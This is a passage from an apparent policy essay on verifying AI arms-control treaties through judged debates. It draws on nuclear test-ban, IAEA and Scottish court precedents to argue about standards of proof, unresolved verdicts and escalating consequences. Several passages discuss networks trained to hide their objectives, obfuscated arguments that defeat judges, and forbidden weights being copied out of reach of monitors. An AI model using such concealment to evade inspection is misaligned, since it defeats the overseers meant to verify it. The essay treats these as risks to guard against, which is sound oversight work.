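An agreement that lasts for years will probably need many debates. If a compliant state has a 1 per cent chance of being falsely accused in each debate, and the results are independent, its chance of being falsely accused at least once over 20 debates is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent, the chance in each debate would have to be about 1 in 2,000.

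Treating every unresolved debate as a violation is far worse. In the invented example, the compliant state then has a 50 per cent chance of losing each debate, made up of 1 per cent from mistaken findings and 49 per cent from unresolved debates. Its chance of winning all five debates is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, so there is about a 97 per cent chance that it is wrongly declared a violator at least once.

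Repetition is more useful when unresolved debates default to a verdict of compliance. A violating state then has a 70 per cent chance of escaping detection in each debate, but only a 17 per cent chance of escaping it in all five. A compliant state's risk of a false accusation over five debates is about 5 per cent. The inspecting state can tolerate missing a violation the first time if it will get more chances to catch it before the network does any harm.

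All these figures assume that the results of repeated debates are independent, which may be badly wrong. A judge who couldn't follow the honest case for a network in March may not follow it in June either, and an obfuscated argument that worked once may work again. If each network got the same result every time, five debates would catch no more violators than one. States should therefore be wary of counting a second debate as new evidence unless it uses a different method, a different judge or better access.

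### What the threshold does to behaviour

So far the calculation has taken the network as given and estimated how likely it is to violate. Kaplow argues that this probability is the wrong basis for a standard of proof when the law is meant to influence what people do beforehand. Lowering the standard deters some harmful acts, but it also discourages some harmless ones, because people avoid conduct that a court might mistake for something worse. In Kaplow's analysis, the right standard depends on how many acts of each kind a small change would prevent and how harmful or beneficial those acts are. It depends very little on the probability that a particular defendant is guilty.

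Counting correct verdicts can be misleading. Suppose one legal system deters every harmful act but occasionally punishes an innocent person, so all its convictions are mistaken. In another, everyone commits the offence and the court convicts at random, so all its convictions are correct. Kaplow points out that the first system is obviously better.

The invented example can show both effects. Suppose a state loses 100 units if it is found in violation and gains 40 by secretly violating the agreement. If the default is compliance, the chance of being found in violation is 30 per cent for a violating state and 1 per cent for a compliant one. Violating adds 29 units to the state's expected losses, which is less than the 40 it gains, so the state violates. If the default is violation, the chances are 95 and 50 per cent. Violating then adds 45 units, which is more than the gain, so the state complies.

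But the compliant state now expects to lose 50 units in every debate. If the agreement isn't worth that much to it, it will refuse to sign, or leave. It might also stop building useful networks that interpreters find hard to explain. (This leaves aside the most obvious response, which is that a state will try to change how often debates end unresolved.)

A default that deters violations well can also weaken the case for keeping it. Suppose a default of violation leads most states to comply, and the share of violating networks falls from 10 to 2 per cent. Only 2.6 per cent of unresolved debates then involve violations. This is below the 10 per cent threshold, so a judge using the formula would switch to a default of compliance. The deterrent would disappear and the violations might return. To keep the deterrent, the states would have to go on penalising unresolved cases while knowing that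 nearly all of them involved compliant states. They might promise this in advance, but it would be hard to defend once a particular compliant state was being penalised.

Raising the standard of proof doesn't always protect the innocent. Kaplow's example is investigations that begin when somebody notices harm. A higher standard deters less, so more harm occurs and more investigations follow, each of which may lead to the wrong person. The total number of false findings can go up even though each innocent suspect is less likely to be found liable.

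This is hard to apply directly to two rival states. Kaplow wants the standard that does most for the well-being of everyone in a society, but rivals disagree about whose well-being counts and how much. The calculation also requires knowing how states would respond to different standards, and nobody knows that. Kaplow calls the analysis preliminary and says that even for ordinary courts the necessary evidence isn't readily available.

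The simple formula suits decisions about what to allow better than decisions about what to punish. Kaplow treats licences, drug approvals and company mergers separately because they mainly concern whether to allow something in future. Such decisions are more like choosing a medical treatment, where a doctor weighs how likely the illness is against the treatment's benefits and side effects. Deciding whether a network may run next month is a choice of this kind, so *F*/(*F* + *M*) is a reasonable guide. Deciding whether to punish a state for having trained the network is different, because the punishment is meant to affect what states train next. The same debate could therefore justify keeping a network off without justifying sanctions.

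### Legal words for degrees of proof

Courts usually express standards of proof in words. American civil courts ask for a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not. The intermediate standard is "clear and convincing" evidence, which federal judges in a survey cited by Kaplow put at just under 75 per cent on average. Some people associate proof beyond reasonable doubt with about 95 per cent, but estimates vary widely and many commentators refuse to give a number. Under the formula, a 75 per cent standard implies that a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, and a 95 per cent standard implies that it is 19 times as bad.

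International courts have used a similar range of phrases without attaching percentages. In 1992 a chamber of the International Court of Justice decided part of a boundary dispute between El Salvador and Honduras on the balance of probabilities. The commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia required clear and convincing evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court would infer that Albania knew about the mines only if the facts left no room for reasonable doubt. In 2007, when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide, the Court said that charges of exceptional gravity required "fully conclusive" evidence. It required a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation, for the claim that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent and punish genocide.

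By that reasoning, an accusation that a state trained a network to sabotage its rival's power stations would need very strong proof. But the more serious the alleged violation, the worse it is to miss a real one. Kaplow notes that multiplying the stakes on both sides by the same amount leaves the balance unchanged. A high standard makes sense only if the harm from a false accusation grows faster than the harm from a missed violation, and with dangerous AI systems the opposite might be true.

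A standard stated in words can also hide real disagreement. Kaplow notes that civil law countries don't clearly separate criminal and non-criminal standards of proof and describe them in terms of the judge's belief, so lawyers from different systems may agree to the same phrase and expect different things. A number is clearer, but the states must still say what it applies to. The earlier accusation of grid sabotage rested on three points. If each is 90 per cent likely and they are independent, there is only a 73 per cent chance that all three are true, so the accusation would meet a 90 per cent standard applied to each point but not one applied to the whole accusation.

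Some scholars reject probability thresholds. One proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that proof should rule out every relevant way of being wrong, even the improbable ones. For a neural network, the agreement could list innocent explanations that the inspecting state must exclude by experiment. The judge would then not have to invent a percentage, but the two states would argue about the list.

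### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

The closest historical example of a dispute about how much proof is enough is the one over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. The treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing it from 1976, although the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. An explosion's size is a single number, so it should have been far easier to check than a network's objective. Yet the two sides argued about it for more than a decade, as van der Vink and Paine (1993) describe in *The Politics of Verification*.

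The United States had no instruments at the Soviet test sites, so it estimated the size of each explosion from seismic waves arriving at stations elsewhere, using a formula based on American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, explains that this made Soviet tests look bigger than American tests of the same size. The hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. American scientists had seen the problem in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

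When American monitors began reporting Soviet tests well over the limit, the Carter administration complained privately and the Soviet Union rejected the complaint. In 1977 a scientific panel advising the monitors agreed that they needed to correct for the geology. But it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. Van der Vink and Paine point out that this made a legal test near the limit more likely to look like a violation.

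The panel had in effect chosen which mistake it preferred to make and built that choice into the measurement. An official who saw only the resulting yield might apply a low standard of proof for fear of missing a violation, and so allow for the same risk twice. The interpreters in an AI debate could create the same problem by biasing their estimates toward a violation. They should report their best estimate and its uncertainty, and leave the balance between the two kinds of mistake to be set by the rule that both states agreed on.

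Van der Vink and Paine write that the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations between 1981 and 1990. Part of the argument was about what uncertainty meant. Officials described the seismic method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that the true yield would be between half and twice the estimate 95 per cent of the time. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated how the range of likely yields for an explosion measured at 150 kilotons changes with the accuracy of the method and the level of confidence.

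| Confidence | Accurate to a factor of 2 | Accurate to a factor of 1.5 | Accurate to a factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75–300 kt | 100–225 kt | 115–195 kt |
| 80% | 96–236 kt | 116–195 kt | 126–179 kt |
| 50% | 118–191 kt | 130–173 kt | 138–164 kt |

The worst method at 50 per cent confidence gives almost the same range as the best method at 95 per cent, so a range means little without its confidence level. At 95 per cent confidence, there is a 2.5 per cent chance that the true yield is above the range and a 2.5 per cent chance that it is below, but only a yield above the range could violate an upper limit. A 95 per cent range therefore gives 97.5 per cent confidence that the yield is not above the top of the range.

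Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than 1 chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and about the same chance of measuring over 600. A country planning to cheat couldn't count on the measurement being too low, and each illegal test increased the chance that at least one would look like a clear violation.

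A country that obeys a limit on test yields can still appear to break it. If it tests exactly at the limit, about half its tests will measure above it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When it applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. All the estimates were within the scatter expected, at 90 per cent confidence, from tests of 150 kilotons or less. The negotiators had also allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, because nobody can predict a weapon's yield exactly.

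In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency defended the finding of likely violation before Congress. He said that the aim was to verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and that the United States considered a violation likely because it could not yet do so. He was treating an unresolved question as evidence of guilt, a default that the treaty did not contain.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accused the Carter administration of using the 1977 correction to make violations disappear. Tests that had looked like 300 kilotons became legal on paper, it said, and within a year the Soviet Union again seemed to be testing at about twice the limit. Suspicion is reasonable when a government changes its method and the awkward results go away, but the Alaskan explosion had exposed the error nine years before anyone signed the treaty. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in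 *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also attributed the claims of Soviet cheating to a failure to account properly for the difference between the sites.

Later measurements mostly supported the critics of the American findings. In 1988 each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The United States favoured a method called CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a nearby hole to time the shock wave. At the American explosion in Nevada, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit. The State Department said the test was within the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic instruments had measured 140 kilotons, which was under it.

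Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, recalculated the yields of the Soviet tests using two kinds of seismic wave and separate corrections for different parts of the site. Only five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 had estimates above the treaty's limit of 150 kilotons. The highest was 170, and all were consistent with compliance. A test from July 1973, before the treaty, had an estimate of 193 kilotons, high enough for the method to place it confidently above 150. Sykes reported that the estimates still couldn't establish with high confidence whether a test had exceeded the limit by 10 per cent or less. The recalculation therefore removed the support for a charge of large violations, but it didn't prove that every test was legal.

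These sources aren't fully independent, because van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Sykes sat on its advisory panel. But Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designed American nuclear weapons, also told the Senate in 1987 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit.

American governments disagreed about how much certainty they needed, so better seismology wouldn't have settled the whole dispute. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty. They reasoned that they would notice a sustained programme of illegal tests and that one undetected test would bring little military advantage (in effect, that *M* was small). The Reagan administration found the same accuracy inadequate. Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured tighter limits on testing, say it really wanted to keep testing and used doubts about verification to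 delay a complete ban. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, expects a similar contest over limits on AI, in which some technical objections will expose real defects and others will be pretexts used by people who oppose any agreement.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments of 1988 with leading to the treaty's ratification in December 1990. Two states could calibrate AI debates similarly by having their interpreters argue over a mix of clean test networks and networks in which a third party had planted known violations. The judge's record on those networks would provide measured percentages to replace the invented ones used here. This calibration would be rougher than one based on an explosion, because the AI investigator's performance in *AuditBench* varied widely with how the researchers had planted the same behaviour.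 A rival hiding a real violation could also use a method that nobody had tested.

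## Wording the unresolved verdict and fixing its consequences

Even with an agreed standard of proof, some debates will end with neither side meeting it. The judge then has to word that result, and the two states need to know its consequences. The wording needs care because people easily hear "we can't tell" as "guilty, but we can't prove it".

### Scotland's third verdict

Until 2026, Scottish criminal courts could return three verdicts: guilty, not guilty and not proven. Not proven had the same legal effect as not guilty. Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2022), in *Beyond Doubt*, call it a historical accident. In the 17th century, Scottish juries stopped deciding whether the accused was guilty and instead declared whether particular facts were proven or not proven. The judge then decided guilt from those findings. A case in 1728 restored the jury's right to find somebody not guilty, but "not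 proven", once a finding about a particular fact, survived as a second kind of acquittal.

Scotland's not proven verdict never had a legal definition, and the appeal court discouraged trial judges from explaining it, so jurors supplied their own meaning. In the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, 64 mock juries watched a filmed trial, and half of them could return a not proven verdict. Of the 969 people who answered questions afterwards, 70 per cent thought not proven was the right verdict when a jury believed the accused was guilty but lacked the proof. Only 7 per cent thought it made no difference which acquittal the jury chose. Many also thought a court could retry the accused after a not proven verdict (41 per cent, against 23 per cent for not guilty), although the law treated the two alike. The gap was smaller among jurors who had heard the judge explain this, at 26 against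 20 per cent.

Some jurors saw the third verdict as a way to avoid deciding. Almost a third thought a jury should return it when it needed a compromise, and four juries returned it without discussing what it meant. The experiment can't show how often the third verdict changed a result, because 64 juries were too few to detect any but a very large difference.

Munro interviewed ten people who had reported a crime and held a group discussion with five more, mostly about rape cases. They found little comfort in the verdict, although its supporters had hoped it would at least console such people by showing that the jury had believed them. One participant compared it to failing a test with 49 per cent when the pass mark was 50. The sample was small, and none of the participants could know how a verdict of not guilty would have felt. The accused also had a grievance, because many people take this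 kind of acquittal to mean "probably did it", which leaves a stigma.

The Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2025), which became law on 30 October 2025, abolished the "not proven" verdict. According to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025), the change applied to new trials from 1 January 2026 and was made because the verdict had no definition, carried a stigma and denied people closure. On the same day, the majority needed to convict rose from 8 of 15 jurors to 10. The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) explains that the government raised the majority partly because of objections from the society, which had wanted to keep the third verdict as a safeguard against wrongful convictions. Whether or not the verdict ever worked that way, the government considered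 the number of verdicts and the difficulty of convicting together, and two states drafting an AI agreement should do the same.

Scotland's "not proven" verdict had no definition and no effect of its own. An AI agreement can define "unresolved" and give it its own consequences, which should remove much of the confusion. The stigma will be harder to remove. If most jurors read "not proven" as "guilty", a rival government's legislators will probably read "unresolved" the same way, and they will have more reason to.

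### Verdicts on the state and verdicts on the evidence

In older Scottish practice, the jury reported on the facts and someone else drew the conclusion. That is a better model for an AI agreement than the "not proven" verdict that grew out of it. The judge could decide separately whether anyone has shown, to the agreed standard, that the network violates the agreement, and whether anyone has shown that it complies. A yes to the first question would allow sanctions, and a yes to the second would let the network run. If both answers are no, the debate is unresolved. Because the judge does not choose a middle verdict, there is less temptation to use one as a compromise.

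Some agreements would need only one of these questions. If the only possible consequence is a sanction, "violation shown" and "violation not shown" are enough. The Law Society of Scotland's *Not proven and back again* describes a survey in which Scottish lawyers preferred a similar pair, "proven" and "not proven", to the existing system. Chalmers and colleagues considered the same pair and rejected it. Its drawback for neural networks is that none can ever be cleared. A network that withstood every attack would get the same verdict as one that avoided a violation finding only because the training records were missing. This matters a great deal if the state needs a clearance before it can switch the network on.

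In the electricity grid example used earlier, the judge might write:

*On the evidence available on 1 June, the judge cannot determine whether this network has an objective to attack the other state's electricity grid. The inspected state has not produced the records of the last stage of training. The judge does not find that it has violated the agreement.*

This finding concerns one network, one question and one date. It identifies the missing evidence and who holds it, so both governments know what would reopen the case. If the records turn up in July, the judge can issue a new finding and nobody has to withdraw an accusation. A verdict that "the state is in doubtful compliance" would be much harder to undo, and it would cast suspicion on networks nobody had examined.

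If the verdict is worded carefully, the two governments can find the answer in its text when they later argue about what the judge decided. Careful wording won't stop a hostile politician from leaving out the last sentence when quoting it, though.

### When nuclear inspectors cannot verify

For more than fifty years, nuclear inspection has included a finding about the evidence. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the model for their safeguards agreements. Paragraph 19 applies when the agency's Board of Governors concludes that inspectors are "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. The Board may then report the state to the UN Security Council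 and General Assembly, which also receive reports of proven non-compliance.

The paragraph partly protects the state by requiring the Board to consider how much assurance the inspections have already provided and to give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer more. But the state can't delay matters by asking for arbitration, because the arbitration clause excludes these findings. Paragraph 18 also lets the Board demand urgent action while another dispute is under way.

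Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains the reasoning using a negotiating history that the US government kept classified until the 1990s. The negotiators thought it unlikely that the agency could ever prove diversion, because inspectors were more likely to find signs of work that might lead to a bomb than a finished one. Paragraph 19 was meant for cases where the agency had done what it could and suspicion remained. For the same reason, the model agreement covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so inspectors need not show how the material was meant to be used.

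Carlson reads paragraph 19 as a way for the Board to reach a finding of non-compliance, though the paragraph doesn't use that word. On his reading, enough unresolved suspicion becomes a finding against the state, whereas on a more literal reading it remains a finding about what the agency knows, merely reported to the same place as a finding of non-compliance. An AI agreement should state which reading applies, since the inspected state will insist on the literal one and its rival on Carlson's.

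Carlson doesn't think the Board can conclude that a state diverted material just because the Board doesn't know what the material was for. A state that failed to declare nuclear work has to explain why, but the explanation may be innocent. South Korea in 2004 and Egypt a few years later had both failed to declare material or activities, and the Board called the breaches serious but did not find non-compliance. Carlson attributes these failures to causes such as poor training and weak oversight. He also complains that, after six reports of non-compliance, nobody had yet defined the term.

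### Iran from 2025 to 2026

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board of Governors made two separate findings about Iran in one resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over nuclear material at undeclared sites was non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material.

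The first finding was based on Iran's conduct. Iran had cleaned up sites before inspectors could sample them properly and had given no credible explanation for the uranium particles they found. In the terms used here, it had not met its burden of production. The second finding concerned a gap in the agency's knowledge. The agency had concluded that Iran once kept undeclared material at three sites, but could not tell whether that material had since been used up, mixed with declared stocks or kept out of inspectors' sight.

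The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The Board postponed reporting Iran to the Security Council, leaving the report's timing and content to be decided at a later meeting.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. In September the two sides agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in response to another critical Board resolution in November (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). A year after its original findings, the Board repeated them in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) but again sent no report to the Council.

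By 2026 the phrase "not able to verify" covered much more than it had in 2025, when the doubt was mostly about old material at undeclared sites. It now also covered a large stock of highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared but inspectors had been unable to check for a year. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) gives the stock enriched to 60 per cent as 972 pounds, or about 440 kilograms. Anyone who read only the phrase would miss this change, which is a good reason for an AI judge to specify what is missing each time instead of repeating a standard sentence.

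On 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after finding Iran non-compliant, the Board voted 23 to 3 to report it to the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the report and both have vetoes. According to Tabnak's *مخالفت روسیه و چین با برگزاری نشست شورای امنیت علیه ایران* (2026), the Council did vote 11 to 2 to hold a meeting, which is a procedural matter to which the veto doesn't apply. In November the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran had provided no information about its declared nuclear material since June 2025.

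Iran's ambassador to the agency argued that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Iran's president said that the country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Both statements may be sincere, since a deal might end the threat of more strikes, but the second also makes access something to bargain with. Carlson notes that the model agreement allows for cases where a state temporarily can't open a site safely. The state must then promptly work out another way for the agency to do its job, and Carlson considers it uncooperative if it makes no honest effort to do so. An AI agreement needs a similar rule for cases where a fire has destroyed records or an enemy has attacked a data centre.

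Paragraph 19 gave the Board the power to act but set no deadline. The Board could leave the matter open as long as its members found convenient, and Iran never knew what consequences another month of silence would bring. Some of the Board's pressure also left it with less information, because its resolution of November 2025 led Iran to abandon the agreed inspection procedure.

### Defaults hidden in voting rules

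When a committee has to vote on what comes next, another default determines what happens if the vote fails. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. They can do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

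The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has the opposite rule. An on-site inspection needs at least 30 votes in an Executive Council of 51. Once inspectors have arrived and filed a progress report, the default reverses and they carry on unless a majority of the Council votes to send them home. (Nobody has used this procedure, since the treaty isn't in force.)

Suppose that 28 members of a 51-member council want an inspection and 23 don't. Under the test ban rule, there is no inspection, because approval takes 30 votes. Under the chemical weapons rule, the inspection goes ahead, because opponents need 39 votes to stop it. It would go ahead even if only 13 members wanted it. An abstention has the same effect as a no vote under the test ban rule and as a yes vote under the chemical weapons rule.

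A third design is in Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and lifted UN sanctions. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. Sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a single government could bring the sanctions back.

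Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed a week later. IAEA (2025), a resolution the agency's Board adopted that November, records that the old sanctions resolutions applied again from 28 September. Russia and China maintained that the three European governments had not followed the deal's procedures and that the return of sanctions had no legal force. The United States had tried to use the same mechanism in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and most of the Council replied that it was no longer a participant. Even an automatic rule can therefore lead to a dispute over who was entitled to trigger it.

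| Decision | Votes needed | If the votes are not there |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a chemical weapons challenge inspection | 31 of 41 | The inspection goes ahead |
| Start a test ban inspection | 30 of 51 | No inspection |
| End a test ban inspection after the progress report | 26 of 51 | The inspection continues |
| Keep UN sanctions on Iran lifted under resolution 2231 | 9 of 15 and no veto | Sanctions return |
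| Impose new UN sanctions | 9 of 15 and no veto | No sanctions |

A favourable voting rule doesn't help if no government is willing to make an accusation. No state has ever requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They write that states don't make such requests when a great power backs the suspected violator. For an AI treaty with many members, they propose inspections that begin automatically when monitors detect unusual computing activity. Between two hostile rivals, eagerness to accuse is probably a bigger problem than reluctance. An automatic trigger might still help, because a government could submit to an inspection without conceding that its rival's suspicions were reasonable.

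When an agreement has only two parties, each state can veto any joint decision, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the default. If a network stays off until both states agree to release it, the inspecting state can keep it off forever. If it may run until both agree to stop it, the inspected state will never agree. Neither rule is satisfactory for long, so the agreement needs either a fixed expiry date or a panel that can decide without both governments' consent.

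### Three disputes without a judge

Recent nuclear disputes between great powers show what can happen when no such panel exists. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing one. It later identified the missile as the 9M729, and Russia replied that the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres.

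The American evidence came from intelligence that the United States was reluctant to publish. In November 2018 the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, gave a fuller account. He said Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles intended for ships or aircraft, and had then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister to foreign officers and journalists. The United States stayed away, arguing that looking at a missile can't show how far it flies. A state would be making a similar offer if it let its rival look at a network's weights but not run experiments on them.

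Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, and its joint commission could only act if both sides agreed. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, Russia followed, and the treaty ended that August. According to the American government, Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile during the five years of argument. NATO's members backed the American finding. But nobody outside the dispute had the authority to rule on it, so the only remedy left was to end the treaty, which released every party, including Russia, from the ban.

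New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. The two countries halted inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russia's compliance. It called the refusal of inspections a breach, but said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed under the warhead limit throughout 2022. As with Iran, the finding about conduct was separate from the finding about missing evidence.

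President Putin suspended Russia's participation the following month, though he promised to keep to the numerical limits. The United States then stopped sending Russia most of the data and notifications that the treaty required, so both sides had responded to a lack of information by supplying less. The United States described its steps as proportionate and reversible, but it had not reversed them when the treaty expired in February 2026.

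That same month, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. Decoupling means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. Daley notes that the technique is real, but that its effectiveness depends on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the construction and the other traces an explosion would leave. China denied the charge.

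Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the test ban treaty's monitoring stations, replied that its system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. It later emerged that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two small seismic events twelve seconds apart. The organisation said it could not establish their cause from that data alone. Its network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller.

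The American charge and the organisation's reply can both be true. Floyd described what the instruments had recorded, and a test small enough or muffled enough would have left no clear record. His statement therefore neither clears China nor confirms the charge. Because the treaty was not in force, nobody could demand an inspection to find out more. The doubt also had no set consequence, so each government was free to draw its own conclusion. President Trump had already announced in October 2025 that the United States would test its own weapons "on an equal basis", citing other countries' testing programmes.

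### A ladder of consequences for AI

Daley recommends that states agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access. An unresolved debate needs its own set of steps, because the inspected state may have done nothing wrong. These steps could range from a narrow request for more evidence to a partial suspension of the other side's promises.

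| Step | What happens | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| More access | The inspected state supplies a particular record or allows a particular test | The rival keeps whatever it has learned |
| Second panel | New judges examine the open question by a different method | The time it takes, and the secrets more people have seen |
| Deadline | The missing evidence is due by a fixed date | Very little, if a panel can grant an extension |
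| Hold on deployment | The network stays off, or runs only on monitored test machines | The use lost during the hold |
| Suspension of reciprocal duties | The inspecting state stops keeping some of its own promises | Whatever it builds or copies in the meantime |

Requesting more access is the least reversible of the first four steps, even though it looks the mildest. A government can lift a hold a day after imposing it, but it can't make a rival forget how a military network works. The request should therefore cover only the missing evidence. In the sample finding above, the judge needs the records of the last stage of training, so the inspecting state shouldn't use the open question to demand the whole archive.

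A second panel is worth having only if it does something new, because the same method may fail again in the same way (see the earlier discussion of repeated debates). A panel with new interpreters or permission to retrain a copy of the network would be more useful than three more judges reading the old transcript. It should receive only the question that the first judge couldn't answer, or the states will argue the entire case again.

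The deadline needs a consequence. The IAEA's Board repeatedly told Iran to act "without delay", without committing itself to a particular response if Iran didn't. An AI agreement could give the inspected state 30 days, with one extension if the panel finds the state is making an honest effort. When the time runs out, the next step would begin without another vote.

A hold on deployment is formally reversible, but delay matters more for AI than for most weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that the AI development cycle lasts 6 to 24 months, so a compliant state that gets its network back after a year may find it obsolete. The agreement could reduce this harm by letting the state continue research on monitored machines during the hold, and by having the hold lapse on a fixed date unless the panel renews it.

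Suspending reciprocal duties is the most dangerous step. General treaty law allows a state to suspend a treaty in response to a material breach, which Ifft, following the Vienna Convention, defines as repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. An unresolved debate doesn't establish either. States that want this option have to authorise it expressly, and they should list the duties it covers. Market access and the sharing of safety research would be fairly safe choices, since either side can restore them. The list should leave out the ban on dangerous networks, because if the inspecting state trains a forbidden network during a three-month suspension, the weights will still exist when the suspension ends. It should also leave out inspection rights, because suspending them would remove the means of settling the question, as happened under New START.

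### Why copying changes the order

The steps run roughly from mild to severe, but the states may not be able to take them in that order. A suspect missile remains in its depot while diplomats argue, so they can still ask for its destruction later. But a network is a file that somebody can copy to another data centre in hours, and the inspected state would then again have to prove a negative, that no copy remained. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

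In the previous section's invented example, 12.8 per cent of unresolved debates concerned violating networks. Suppose also that a violating network has a 1 per cent chance each day of being copied out of reach or connected to something it can damage. The chance of this happening during a 90-day review is about 60 per cent, so a hold on a violating network that began on day 91 would come too late more often than not.

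For an unresolved case picked at random, one day without a hold carries a 0.128 per cent chance of irreversible harm (12.8 per cent times 1 per cent), while one day with a hold carries an 87.2 per cent chance of keeping a compliant network idle. The hold is worthwhile if the harm is more than about 680 times as bad as losing a compliant network for a day, which is roughly two years of lost use. A hold is probably worthwhile for a network able to shut down a country's electricity supply. If the daily risk is only 0.01 per cent, the harm would have to equal about 187 years of lost use, and letting the network run while the review continues becomes much easier to justify.

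So where copying or deployment is a serious risk, a short hold should begin on the day the judge announces that the debate is unresolved, and run alongside the request for more evidence. The milder steps then determine how long the hold lasts. Where the network is already running hospitals or power stations, switching it off may be dangerous, and the states might have to limit what it can do instead. A hold also works only if monitors can see that the network is off and that nobody has moved the weights. A hold is easiest to carry out safely and verify if the debate takes place before deployment, while the only copy is still on machines that both states are watching.

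## How the default rewards or punishes deliberate confusion

The calculations so far assume a fixed share of unresolved debates, but both states can change it. The inspected state can obfuscate, and the inspecting state can obstruct by keeping up doubts about a network that complies. Whether either tactic is worthwhile depends largely on which verdict applies when the judge can't decide.

A small game shows how this works. Its numbers are invented and in arbitrary units, and nobody has measured them for real states.

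### Why a violator would obfuscate

Suppose a state gains 10 by secretly training a forbidden network and loses 20 if the verdict is a violation. If it doesn't obfuscate, the judge finds the violation 70 per cent of the time and wrongly clears the network the other 30 per cent. The state's expected payoff is 10 − 0.7 × 20, or −4, so it would do better to comply and get 0.

Now suppose the state spends 1 on obfuscation, for example by training the network to hide its objective or by burying a false claim among thousands of true ones. The judge finds the violation in only 5 per cent of debates and clears the network in another 5 per cent. The other 90 per cent end unresolved.

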